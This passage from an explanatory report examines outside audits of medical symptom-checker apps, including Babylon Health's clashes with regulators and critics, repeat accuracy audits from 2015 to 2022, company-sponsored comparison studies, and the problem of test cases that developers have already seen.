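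Johri told Digital Health News that Babylon had never intended to claim its system could do better than doctors "in natural settings" (*Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'*, 2018). The paper supports him, but the press release had promised advice "on-par with top-rated practicing clinicians" to anyone, anywhere, and Bloomberg had reported Babylon as saying that its software could assess common conditions more accurately than doctors in tests. Babylon responded to criticism of its advertising by defending the much more cautious paper.

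Johri also promised a larger study in real-world conditions. In December 2019, Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* reported that Babylon still had no peer-reviewed randomised trials, though it said it was planning some. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in a journal in November 2020, reports the 2018 experiment again. It drops the exam test, cites the *Lancet* letter, publishes the vignettes and adds confidence intervals for the doctors' averages, though not for Babylon's scores. It also calls the improvement over other symptom checkers "considerable", where the 2018 paper had called it "significant". Peer review and outside criticism had improved the paper, but the new version came out more than two years after the original made headlines.

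### The attempt to stop an inspection report

Before the exam claim, Babylon had already gone to court over a critical report by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England. In July 2017 the commission had inspected Babylon's online service, in which patients spoke to human GPs by video. It did not assess the chatbot's accuracy, so the episode is evidence only of how Babylon treated outside scrutiny.

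The inspectors worried that patients could misuse prescriptions and that Babylon did not always share information with a patient's regular GP. Prospect quotes their finding that in some areas the service "was not providing safe care". They also reported that patients found the doctors polite and felt listened to.

Babylon asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the commission from publishing its report. The court refused on 8 December 2017, and the commission published the report that day. Babylon then withdrew its remaining legal challenge and agreed to pay the commission's costs of £11,000, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017). The commission's director of governance said the hearing had not changed the substance of the report.

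Babylon continued the argument in public. In Digital Health News' *Babylon Health Services says it has ‘duty’ to point out CQC ‘shortcomings’* (2017), Butt says that the inspectors had made key errors and did not understand digital services. Emails later released under freedom of information law showed that Babylon had also privately threatened to sue the regulator for any commercial damage from the report, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018). Babylon also alleged an appearance of bias, because the chief inspector of primary care had roles at two organisations that Babylon considered potential competitors.

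Some of these responses may have been fair. A company has a right to correct errors, the regulator did make minor amendments, and it is proper to raise a conflict of interest. Asking a court to keep the whole report from patients was much harder to justify.

Babylon nevertheless fixed much of what the inspectors had criticised. The commission returned in February 2019 and, in a report that December, rated the service "good" overall and "outstanding" for leadership. By then, Babylon was checking prescriptions daily and had limited its GPs to a set list of medicines. It also asked patients at every consultation whether it could share the details with their own GP, and about half agreed, Digital Health News reported. The commission could demand changes and return to check that Babylon had made them, which the chatbot's outside testers had no power to do.

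### David Watkins and the chest pain cases

David Watkins, a cancer consultant at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, was the most persistent of these testers. From 2017 he posted his results on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. He told Pulse (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*) that he had entered common complaints such as colds, chest pain and breathlessness, along with "red flag" symptoms that should prompt an urgent response. He recorded some sessions on video so others could see his entries and the app's responses.

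His main concern was chest pain. In September 2019, he entered the symptoms of a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. According to Undark, the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack as possible non-emergency causes. When he changed only the patient's sex, it added serious heart problems to the possible causes and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

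A system that uses real disease rates will estimate a lower chance of a heart attack for a woman than for a man, so a difference between the sexes is not in itself wrong. But by Babylon's own method, the harm from missing a heart attack should still have weighed heavily in the advice. Babylon responded in a conciliatory tone on Twitter. In a blog post, it acknowledged that bias in health care was a problem but defended its symptom checker's performance.

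Watkins revealed his identity in February 2020, at a Royal Society of Medicine event and on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The broadcast included another of his cases, a 67-year-old male smoker with central chest pain. The chatbot suggested gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) or a sickle cell crisis, and told him to see a GP within six hours. Amitava Banerjee, a consultant cardiologist, confirmed on the programme that a heart attack was far more likely, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11; Dr. Watkins–and Newsnight–return fire (UK)*. Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, maintained that the chatbot gave people safe information and let them seek help in time.

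In a far more aggressive written statement that week, Babylon called Watkins a "troll" who had posted "over 6,000 misleading attacks" and had refused to meet the company. Watkins told Pulse that he had asked in May 2018 for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators and received no acknowledgement. He had also reported his concerns to the medicines regulator, which replied in August 2019. He says in Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) that the company had never disputed the accuracy of any individual tweet.

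To support its case, Babylon published figures on how Watkins had used the app. Lovett's *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic by publicly analyzing his search, data* reports the company's defence that the statistics were about made-up cases and that it would never publish a real patient's data. Even so, anyone who planned to test the app now knew that Babylon could count their sessions and use the figures against them. Watkins worried more that the company's own clinicians might hesitate to raise safety concerns.

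### Twenty errors out of how many?

Babylon said that Watkins had run 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them. A panel of its senior clinicians had reviewed these and attributed most of them to misrepresentation or mistakes by Watkins. The panel accepted 20 as "genuine errors", which Babylon said it had fixed immediately. The company divided these 20 errors by the 2,400 tests to calculate an error rate of 0.8%.

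Watkins disputed nearly all of this. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’* reports his estimate that he had completed 800 or 900 full sessions, many of them repeats, and that about a third had produced errors. The error rate depends heavily on whose numbers go on each side of the division:

| What counts as an error | Out of Babylon's 2,400 tests | Out of 850 full sessions |
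|---|---|---|
| The 20 errors that Babylon accepted | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| The 100 or so results that Watkins questioned, by Babylon's count | 4.2% | 12% |
| A third of Watkins's sessions, or about 280 | 12% | 33% |

Babylon may have counted sessions that Watkins abandoned halfway, which would explain part of the gap. More importantly, none of these percentages estimates how often the chatbot failed its users. That would take a random sample of what real users typed, but Watkins chose cases he thought might go wrong and then retested the ones that did.

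Suppose a tester tries 50 different complaints and one gets dangerous advice. He enters that one nine more times to make sure, then once a month for two years to see whether the company has fixed it. If the tool fails every time, he has 34 failures in 83 runs, or 41%. If he also enters 1,000 ordinary colds and the tool handles them all correctly, the rate falls to 3%, though the fault and the danger to a patient with that complaint are the same.

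Watkins's central claim was that the chatbot missed obvious heart attacks and that Babylon had left the problem in place for years. A tester can show that such a fault exists with one clear case that other people can repeat, and that it persists by entering the same case later and getting the same result. Thousands of good answers to other questions do not count against either claim. Babylon's 0.8% figure would have been a relevant reply if Watkins had said that most of the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

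A fault that appears in a small share of tests can also affect many patients. Babylon told Undark that people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times. If one session in 1,000 involved symptoms like those of the 67-year-old smoker, the fault would have affected more than 1,700 sessions.

Watkins's findings are limited for the same reason. He estimated that a third of his sessions went wrong, but neither that figure nor Babylon's 0.8% shows how often the chatbot failed ordinary users. His tests also could not show that the chatbot was more dangerous than a telephone line or a tired GP, because he did not put the same cases to either.

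Babylon had conceded that 20 of the faults were real. But it would not tell MedCity News which errors it had corrected, so outsiders could not check whether it had fixed the faults that Watkins had published. At the Royal Society of Medicine, Grimes called Watkins's findings "old news", which implies that the faults were gone, but Watkins said that some he had first reported in 2017 were still there. Babylon could have settled much of this dispute by publishing a list of the 20 cases with the date of each fix.

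Babylon challenged Watkins to publish all his data for "any objective expert" to assess. Independent analysis was a good idea, but the company was better placed to start it, because it had logs of his sessions and presumably knew which version of the software had produced each answer. Critics on Twitter pointed out that Babylon had not published any randomised trials of its own.

Babylon's other main defence was that people had used its AI millions of times and no patient had reported harm. This is weak evidence, because someone who has a heart attack after being told to wait for a GP may never connect the two, or may not survive to report it. To find such cases, the company would have had to follow up its users or link its records to hospital data.

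### How other companies replied to tests

Journalists and a consumer group ran small tests of several symptom checkers in these years, which give some idea of whether Babylon's behaviour was typical. In 2017, *Wired UK* compared several products with help from Fraser and Wong, and Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses such as asthma and shingles. Fraser told Undark that he had no view of any of the companies beforehand. He and Wong had seen Babylon's software do badly in this test before they wrote to *The Lancet*.

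Pulse, a magazine for GPs, tried four services, including Ada and NHS 111 Online. Its cases included a bruised rib, a dental abscess, shingles and a kidney infection, and the testers entered each one twice, once as an anxious patient and once as a calm one. The advice sometimes changed with the patient's mood. One service told the anxious man with the bruised rib to call an ambulance, but told the calm one he could see a GP or manage at home. The same service wrongly suggested that a 75-year-old woman with shingles might have meningitis and should call an ambulance.

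All four providers responded calmly to Pulse. Ada said it was happy that the tests confirmed "almost 90% accuracy", but a handful of cases is weak evidence for that figure. The team behind 111 Online said the service was designed to direct people to the right care, not to diagnose them. Another provider argued that its results were all safe even if they were not all accurate. The fourth said it had "never missed a serious case", which it could hardly have known without following up every user. Companies tend to object to small samples only when the results are bad, and these results gave them little reason to object.

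The consumer organisation Which? tested Babylon, Ada and the NHS 111 service for *Can you trust AI symptom checkers?*, using two cases designed by a GP. One was insomnia with underlying mental health problems, and the other was flu symptoms that might be meningitis. Ada's app did not suggest meningitis or ask about key symptoms that would help to rule it out. Ada objected to this test too, saying its app would have raised the possibility if the testers had entered a severe headache instead of a moderate one, and a fever instead of "not sure". Which? tried those answers, and the app still did not mention meningitis.

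Ada's reply was wrong but much more useful than Babylon's 0.8% figure, because Ada made a specific prediction about the product that anyone with a phone could check in a few minutes. Babylon also gave Which? a specific answer. Its chatbot had suggested meningitis once the testers added more symptoms, but allowed up to six hours before seeking medical help. Experts consulted by Which? thought this was too long for such a dangerous illness. Babylon insisted that six hours was appropriate, but did not attack the testers.

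No other company in these exchanges insulted a tester, published data about one or went to court. Digital Health News says Babylon had also threatened publications with legal action. Babylon looks like an outlier, though the comparison is not quite fair to it. Ada answered two short articles, whereas Babylon faced a critic who posted about it for three years while it was also seeking NHS contracts and investors. Other companies might have behaved worse under the same pressure. Ada and another company, Avey, ran comparative studies of their own, which raised different problems.

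### The 2023 bankruptcy

Babylon went bankrupt in 2023. Digital Health News reported at the time that two of its American subsidiaries had filed in the US Bankruptcy Court in Delaware. There is no good evidence that the outside tests caused the collapse, so it doesn't show that the critics were right.

The timing suggests that outside criticism did little damage to Babylon's business at first. The company had about 300 employees in early 2018, before the exam claim and the *Lancet* letter. In the summer of 2019, more than six months after the letter appeared, it raised $550 million in a round led by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. By the end of that year it had about 1,500 employees and a valuation of more than $2 billion.

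Criticism may still have lost Babylon some goodwill in the NHS. Lovett writes that soon after the dispute about the exam, officials began to delay GP at Hand's expansion over patient safety concerns. But GP at Hand was a medical practice with human doctors, and it faced other objections. The Royal College of General Practitioners, for example, complained that it took on the easier patients and left the rest to other surgeries.

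Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, discusses Babylon as part of a wider criticism of "blitzscaling", or growing a technology company as fast as possible. She argues that Babylon's promises of efficiency undermined fair access to care and the authority of clinicians in the NHS. Making the chatbot more accurate would not have resolved most of these criticisms, because they concern the whole business.

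## Repeat audits and whether the products improved, 2018–2022

Babylon was only one company, so its disputes are poor evidence on whether symptom checkers in general improved after 2015. In 2020 Schmieding and colleagues repeated the 2015 audit to find out. They used the same 45 vignettes and correct answers, so harder or easier cases could not explain a change in the scores. They concluded that average triage performance had not improved in five years. That is correct, but the tools' mistakes had changed a great deal.

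### The average and the individual tools

The median tool gave the right triage advice in 59.1% of cases in 2015 and 55.8% in 2020. This small drop probably means nothing. Excluding tools that never advised self-care, the median was 59.5% in both years (11 tools in 2015 and 17 in 2020).

Five of the eight triage tools remaining from 2015 improved, and the median for all eight rose from 55.9% to 58.3%. This is weak evidence of progress, because if each tool were equally likely to get better or worse, at least five would improve 36% of the time. One of them, Symptomate, never advised self-care in the 2015 audit but did by 2020.

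The evidence of improvement is stronger for diagnosis. The median tool put the right disease first in 35.5% of cases in 2015 and 45.5% in 2020, and six of the seven diagnostic tools in both samples improved. Two tools, Everyday Health and Symptomate, came close to the 72.1% that doctors had scored in 2016, though neither handled all 45 cases.

Diagnosis improved, but triage did not. When a tool listed the correct disease first, its advice on urgency was wrong 38% of the time, the same share as in 2015.

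### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Schmieding and colleagues also counted how often each type of case received each kind of advice. The table covers the tools that could give all three kinds, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

| Correct answer | Year | Advised emergency care | Advised non-emergency care | Advised self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2015 | 103 of 130 (79%) | 22 (17%) | 5 (4%) |
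| Emergency | 2020 | 116 of 202 (57%) | 80 (40%) | 6 (3%) |
| Non-emergency | 2015 | 41 of 128 (32%) | 74 (58%) | 13 (10%) |
| Non-emergency | 2020 | 26 of 205 (13%) | 147 (72%) | 32 (16%) |
| Self-care | 2015 | 23 of 127 (18%) | 46 (36%) | 58 (46%) |
| Self-care | 2020 | 6 of 193 (3%) | 99 (51%) | 88 (46%) |

Between 2015 and 2020, the tools' overall accuracy changed little, from 61% to 58.5%, but the share of emergencies they missed rose from 21% to 43%. They also became much less likely to send people to an emergency department unnecessarily. Under-triage rose from 10% to 20% of all evaluations, while over-triage fell from 29% to 22%.

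The tools advised self-care in about a fifth of evaluations in both years. Emergency advice fell from 43% of evaluations to 25%, and advice to see a doctor for non-emergency care rose from 37% to 54%.

A rough calculation suggests that the 2020 tools could tell emergencies from other cases about as well as the 2015 tools, but were less likely to recommend emergency care in general. Psychologists separate these two things with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It takes the share of emergencies flagged and the share of non-emergencies wrongly flagged, converts each into a position on the normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A program that cannot tell the two groups apart scores zero, however often it recommends emergency care. The 2015 tools flagged 79.2% of emergencies and 25.1% of other cases, which gives 0.81 − (−0.67), or about 1.5. The 2020 tools flagged 57.4% and 8.0%,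 which gives 0.19 − (−1.40), or about 1.6. The calculation is rough because it treats many different products as one.

Whether that is worse depends on how common emergencies are and how much harm a missed one does. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users have an emergency. At the 2015 rates, the tools would miss about 10 emergencies and send 238 other people to hospital needlessly. At the 2020 rates, they would miss 21 and send 76 needlessly. The change spares about 15 people a needless trip for each extra emergency missed, so it is an improvement only if a missed emergency does less than about 15 times as much harm as a needless trip. A missed heart attack or stroke surely does more harm than that.

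However, the 2020 tools advised self-care in only six of the 86 emergencies they missed. In the other 80, they told the user to see a doctor. A three-level scale cannot distinguish a visit the same day from one the next week, a difference that might decide whether the patient comes to harm.

### How comparable the two tests were

Differences in the two teams' methods could explain some of the change. Schmieding and colleagues were stricter about which apps they included, dropping any with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a rating below four stars. This should have removed some of the worst products and raised the 2020 average, so the lack of improvement is a little more disappointing.

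The Berlin team also changed one scoring rule. When a tool gave different advice for each disease on its list, Semigran and colleagues had recorded the most urgent advice, while the Berlin team recorded the advice for the disease listed first. The new rule makes a tool look less cautious and could explain some of the missed emergencies, but it affected only K Health, HealthTap and WebMD. Of these, only HealthTap is in the table above, because the other two had no self-care option. If HealthTap had missed all 15 emergencies because of the new rule, the old rule would have raised the 2020 figure from 57% to 65%, still well below 79%.

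One research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, typed in every case, which Schmieding and colleagues call their greatest limitation. Physicians had also added details to the vignettes beforehand, which could have made some emergencies look milder or more severe than they had in 2015.

Product turnover could also explain why the 2020 tools flagged a smaller share of emergencies. They flagged 116 and would have needed to flag 160 to match the 2015 rate. No tool was tested on more than 15 emergencies, so one or two bad newcomers cannot account for the shortfall, but several could. The published comparison of the eight surviving tools gives their overall accuracy but does not report missed emergencies separately. The audit is therefore good evidence that the tools available in 2020 missed more emergencies than those available in 2015, but much weaker evidence that any particular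 company made its product less cautious.

### Other tests from the same years

Two other teams tested large groups of symptom checkers between the 2015 audit and the Berlin one. Both reused many of the 2015 cases.

Between November 2018 and January 2019, a team at Edith Cowan University in Perth searched for tools available to Australians and found 36, of which 19 gave triage advice. The team adapted 30 of the 2015 vignettes and wrote 18 new ones, some about illnesses found mainly in Australia. Two GPs and an emergency specialist confirmed the correct answers on a four-level scale, which split non-emergency care into urgent and non-urgent.

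In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021), Ceney, Tolond and colleagues tested 12 tools available in Britain in February and March 2020. They kept 44 of the 45 original cases, dropping Rocky Mountain spotted fever because it hardly occurs in Europe, and added six, including depression and Covid-19. They used British national guidelines to set the correct level of urgency for each case, also on a four-level scale.

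| Test | Correct diagnosis first | Correct triage | Emergencies flagged | Self-care cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 audit | 34% | 57% | 80% | 33% |
| Australian audit | 36% | 49% | 63% | 40% |
| Ceney and colleagues | 38% | 58% | 71% | 49% |
| Schmieding and colleagues | 46% (median) | 56% (median) | 57% (17 tools) | 46% (17 tools) |

All three later teams found that the tools flagged fewer emergencies than in 2015, so the decline is less likely to have come from how one assistant typed in the symptoms. The teams disagree about the size of the decline. A drop from 80% to 71% could easily be chance, and the Australian team classed a clot in the leg as urgent, while the 2015 audit classed it as an emergency.

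In the Australian results, the tools recommended non-urgent care or self-care for 10% of emergencies, so most of the emergencies they missed still got advice to seek care urgently. But one tool, Family Doctor, recommended self-care for acute liver failure and non-urgent care for a stroke. Another, run by the American Association of Retired Persons, found no possible causes when the tester entered three heart attack symptoms together (chest pain, sweating and breathlessness). When the tester entered chest pain alone, it listed 51 possible causes, with heart attack second.

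Ceney and colleagues reported one clear improvement, in self-care cases, but most of it probably comes from which tools were in the sample. The tools they tested were right in 49% of these cases, compared with 33% in 2015, and they took this as a sign that symptom checkers had developed. But the 11 tools in the 2015 audit that could recommend self-care had already got 46% of self-care cases right, and the 17 comparable tools in Berlin also scored 46%.

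Aleksandar Ćirković, an eye doctor, used far fewer cases but tested the same four apps twice. For *Evaluation of Four Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Self-Diagnosis Apps on Three Diagnoses*, he entered the symptoms of a glaucoma attack, a retinal tear and dry eyes into Ada, Babylon, Buoy and Your.MD in 2018 and again in 2020. Each app could earn three points for diagnosis and three for advice. Ada fell from 3 to 2 on diagnosis and from 2 to 1.5 on advice. Your.MD fell from 3 to 1.5 on diagnosis and from 3 to 2 on advice. Babylon stayed at 0 on diagnosis and 1 on advice, and Buoy stayed at 0 on diagnosis and 1.5 on advice.

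These numbers are too small to show a decline, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Among the individual answers, Ada recognised the glaucoma attack, which can blind the affected eye, in 2018 but suggested a cluster headache in 2020. Buoy's score was unchanged because its advice improved for the patient with the torn retina but worsened for the glaucoma patient, for whom its first suggestion was now to seek medical advice within three days.

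Ćirković thought the changes pointed to software that learned from its users. Four Ada employees objected in *Periodic Manual Algorithm Updates and Generalizability* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that three vignettes could not show whether software had learned by itself or been updated by hand, and said that all four companies updated theirs by hand. The objection was right, and Ćirković accepted in *Author's Reply to* (2021) that his method could not settle the question. The Ada employees also reported a 4.8% improvement between 2018 and 2020 in how often Ada's top three suggestions included the right disease, but this came from the company's own tests and nobody outside it could check the figure.

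### What the systematic reviews concluded

In 2019, Chambers and colleagues published a systematic review, which collected and graded 27 studies found by searches up to spring 2018. They judged that there was fairly strong evidence that symptom checkers were worse than health professionals at diagnosis. Triage results varied between studies, though in most the software was more cautious or less accurate than clinicians.

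None of the six studies that looked at safety had found a problem, but most were short and small. Chambers and colleagues therefore cautioned that the lack of evidence of harm did not show that symptom checkers were safe. They added that wrong diagnoses might be less dangerous if symptom checkers were generally cautious. That was reasonable when they wrote it, but the Berlin results suggest that much of the extra caution was gone a year later.

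Wallace and colleagues were more critical in their 2022 review. They concluded that relying on symptom checkers could pose "significant patient safety hazards" and called for an urgent look at how the tools were regulated. Six of the ten studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The 2022 review still included the 2015 audit and other old tests, so its harsher tone than the earlier review's does not show that the products had become more dangerous.

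Another reason the reviews cannot show a trend is that the studies used different cases. WebMD appeared in eight of the ten studies, and it put the right disease first in anywhere from 3% of cases, for patients with hepatitis C, to 53%, on the Australian vignettes. If one product's score can vary this much with the cases, comparing a 2015 average with a 2020 average from different cases reveals very little about progress, which is a strong reason to reuse the same vignettes.

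### Test cases that developers had already seen

The serious drawback of reusing published vignettes is that developers can read them too. If a company trains or tunes its software on the test cases, the score will overstate how well the product handles new ones. This is called test contamination, and it can happen without cheating. A company might reasonably start checking its software with the field's best-known set of cases, then fix whatever goes wrong.

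Ceney and colleagues write that some developers "are believed to use" the 2015 vignettes to develop and validate their systems, without naming any. They argue that any such use had little effect on their results, since they had added six new cases, the tools' scores still varied widely, and the average was no better than in 2015.

These reasons are not very convincing. Only six of the 50 cases were new, so a tool that got 90% of the old cases right and 40% of the new ones would still score 84%. The results would also vary widely if some companies had used the cases and others had not. If two of the 12 tools had each gained 30 points this way, the average would have risen by only five points, which would be hard to notice, but those two tools might have moved to the top of the ranking.

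A better check is to compare each tool's scores on old and new cases, and Ada's own research allows this for one product. The Australian audit had excluded apps that required an account, including Ada. In June 2020, Ada ran its app on all 48 Australian vignettes. *Quality of condition suggestions and urgency advice* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) reports that the app put the right disease first in 65% of them and gave the right triage advice in 63%, each slightly above the best tool's score in the audit.

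They also report the results for the 18 new cases separately, so one can work out the results for the 30 that came from the 2015 set:

| Ada's result | 30 cases adapted from 2015 | 18 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease first | 22 (73%) | 9 (50%) |
| Right disease in top three | 28 (93%) | 12 (67%) |
| Right triage advice | 20 (67%) | 10 (56%) |

Ada did better on the old cases than on the new ones by every measure. Contamination could explain this, but so could the new cases being harder, as cases about unusual Australian illnesses may well be. With so few cases, chance could also explain much of the difference. Checking whether other tools' scores dropped by the same amount on the new cases would help separate these explanations, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that the Australian team had not published its results in that form.

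Contamination, in which companies tune their products on the test vignettes, would raise scores in 2020 but not in 2015, when the vignettes were not yet well known as a test. It therefore casts doubt on the improvement in diagnosis, as Schmieding and colleagues acknowledge, but not on the finding that triage failed to improve. If some companies did tune their products on these vignettes and average triage performance still did not rise, the tools may have done even worse on cases their developers had not seen.

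According to *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, researchers have used the 2015 vignettes to evaluate large language models as well as the older apps. The models' training text may well include the cases and their answers.

### Did criticism make the tools less cautious?

The outside testers may have caused some of the missed emergencies themselves. In the 2015 audit, they criticised symptom checkers for sending too many people to a doctor. A company that acted on this criticism might have set a higher threshold for advising emergency care, and its product might then have begun to miss heart attacks.

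The shift in the tools' mistakes fits this explanation, and it appears even in cases that the tools diagnosed correctly. In 2015, 52 of the 57 triage errors in such cases were over-triage, compared with 46 of 88 in 2020. So the companies, or at least the newer ones, were giving less urgent advice for diseases that their software had recognised.

Other details fit less well with the idea that companies responded to the 2015 criticism. The most memorable criticism was that the tools gave the right advice in only a third of self-care cases. A company responding to that would presumably make its tool recommend self-care more often, but the tools with a self-care option were no more likely to do so in 2020 than in 2015. They mostly replaced "go to the emergency department" with "see a doctor".

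There are several other possible causes. Many of the 2020 tools were not in the first audit, and some developers had replaced question trees and their red-flag rules with systems that weigh probabilities. Health services also had reasons to want fewer emergency referrals. Chambers and colleagues note, for example, that the NHS expected its online 111 service to help manage demand.

Old versions of the same product would support the hypothesis if they showed a change towards less urgent advice soon after July 2015. Release notes or internal emails that mentioned the audit would be stronger evidence. It would also help to know whether the tools the audit found most overcautious changed more than the rest, though some of that difference would appear anyway, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again.

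The hypothesis is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, including in the repeat audits. Schmieding and colleagues describe the fall in caution but do not test any explanation for it. The closest a company comes to admitting this is in Ada's letter about the eye study, where Gilbert and colleagues write that Ada considers "all performance feedback" and builds it into updates when its medical experts think it appropriate. They do not name a change prompted by an outside test. Babylon did say it had fixed 20 errors that Watkins found, but his best-known complaint was that the chatbot was not cautious enough.

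### How to tell whether an audit changed a product

Crediting outside audits for improvements is just as hard. Software changes all the time, so a product that improves after an audit might have improved anyway. To show that the audit caused the improvement, researchers need to test the same products before and after it, on cases the developers have not seen, and compare them with similar products that were not audited.

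It is difficult to compare audited symptom checkers with similar unaudited ones because the 2015 audit covered nearly every free, general symptom checker in English that the researchers could find. Companies that entered the market later could also read the audit, so it may have influenced their products too.

Researchers who tested face-analysis software came closer. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. All three did worst on women with darker skin. The audit, Gender Shades, came out in February 2018, and all three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. In August 2018, Buolamwini and a colleague tested the products again, along with two products from companies the first audit had not named. The table shows the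 difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |

This is much better evidence than anything in the symptom checker record. The companies had not been given the test photographs, which limited the risk that they had tuned their products to them, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point, and a comparison of five companies can't rule that out.

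Later work supports the view that the audit made a difference, but suggests the effect was narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon had by then been publicly named in the 2018 retest. The gap between groups on gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no audit had named. On guessing age, which the audits had not covered, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

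Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. The age result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because age was the hardest task for all three products, and Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points even though it had never been audited. But the gender results are hard to explain without the audits.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that most audits of AI systems happen only once, and that follow-up audits often just repeat the original method.

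## The argument over test cases, testers and company-run studies, 2020–2026

The large outside audits up to 2020 used the 2015 cases or new ones written in a similar way. From 2020, companies published bigger tests of their own, and academics began to study the test method. They found that a symptom checker's score depended heavily on who typed in the symptoms and which doctors set the correct answers. The effect of company sponsorship is harder to see than one might expect.

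### Two companies that won their own tests

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, December 2020) compared eight apps and seven GPs on 200 vignettes. Ada paid for the study, and 16 of its 17 authors list Ada as their affiliation. The exception was Hamish Fraser of Brown University, who had co-written the *Lancet* letter about Babylon two years earlier.

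The study had more safeguards than most. Three outside practitioners reviewed the cases and set the correct diagnoses, and three others set the urgency. Eight doctors who had never worked for Ada typed in the cases. Another panel decided whether each suggested disease matched the right answer, without knowing which app or doctor it came from. The team also checked every recorded result against a screenshot.

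However, Ada and its consultant chose nearly everyone involved. Two of the three people who wrote the cases were Ada employees. The third, Jean Challiner, led the writing and played the patient in all the GPs' telephone consultations. The paper describes her as an independent consultant but lists her affiliation as Ada. The three reviewers came from her professional network, and four of the seven GPs had once worked for Ada's telehealth service.

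Ada's app had the right disease among its top three suggestions in 70.5% of cases. Buoy was next at 43.0%, and the GPs averaged 82.1%. These figures count a case as a failure if the app would not handle it, for example because the patient was a child or pregnant. Ada suggested a disease in 99% of cases and Babylon in only 51.5%, or 103 of 200. Babylon's top three included the right disease in 64 of those 103, or 62%. Counting only the cases that each app answered would move Babylon from sixth place to second, behind Ada at 71%. Both ways of counting are defensible, since a patient who gets no suggestions is not helped but is not misled either.

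Ada's advice on urgency was safe in 97.0% of cases, the same as the GPs' average, but Symptomate scored 97.8%, and MedCity News (2020) reports that Babylon's advice matched the recommended urgency most closely. The definition of "safe" was generous. The researchers used six levels of urgency and accepted advice one level too low, so "see primary care within four hours" counted as safe for someone who should have gone to an emergency department.

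Avey, a company in Doha, published a larger study four years later. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) tested Avey's product and five others on 400 vignettes. All six authors worked for Avey. The company's doctors compiled the cases, mostly from exam and training material, and a case entered the test only if at least five of seven outside doctors accepted it. Three outside doctors typed the cases into the symptom checkers. Avey recruited all the outside doctors through the authors' professional networks.

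Avey's product beat the other five apps on six of seven measures of diagnosis, and Ada narrowly won the seventh. The study did not test triage. Hammoud and colleagues express the results as percentage leads, which can be startling, such as Avey's 2,968% lead over Babylon at putting the right disease first. The scores were 67.5% and about 2%, and Babylon scored so low mainly because it gave no list of diseases in 351 of the 400 sessions.

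One can calculate each rival's score from these leads and compare it with Ada's study. The table shows how often the right disease was in the top three.

| | Ada's study | Avey's study |
|---|---|---|
| Avey | not tested | 87% |
| Ada | 71% | 71% |
| Buoy | 43% | 40% |
| K Health | 36% | 39% |
| WebMD | 36% | 41% |
| Babylon | 32% | 3% |
| Doctors (average) | 82% | 73% |

Two other studies give little sign that Ada inflated its score in its own. Avey's results closely match Ada's for every app both companies tested except Babylon, although they used different cases and typists two years apart. Avey had a commercial reason to make Ada look bad but gave it the same score that Ada had given itself. The audit by Ceney and colleagues, in which a researcher without clinical training typed in the cases, also ranked Ada first among 12 tools. Ada listed the right disease in its top five in 72% of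 those cases, compared with 78% in its own study.

Avey's 87% has no such support, because the outside audits up to 2020 did not cover its product. Avey's doctors had also written the cases before the testing began, so readers have to trust that nobody tuned the software to those cases. Even without tuning, a company's doctors may describe diseases in the same terms that they or their colleagues used when building the product.

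Wallace and colleagues had found that only two of the studies they reviewed published their vignettes. To its credit, Avey posted all the vignettes, answers and screenshots online, so anyone who doubts its result can run the same cases again, though the company has also had years to study them.

The comparison with doctors is weaker. Ada's GPs could question the "patient" by telephone, while Avey's three doctors read finished vignettes on a website. One of Avey's doctors listed the right disease among the top three in 88.2% of cases, slightly better than Avey's product, and another did so in 62.0%. As in Babylon's 2018 study, whether the software beat the doctors depended largely on which doctors were chosen.

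### Six testers and one app

Healthily, a London company formerly called Your.MD, had reason to care about testing methods because its app came last for diagnosis in Ada's study. It funded a project at Imperial College London, where researchers set out to measure accuracy and ended up criticising the use of vignettes. The funding was unconditional and, according to the paper, Healthily had no role in the design or analysis.

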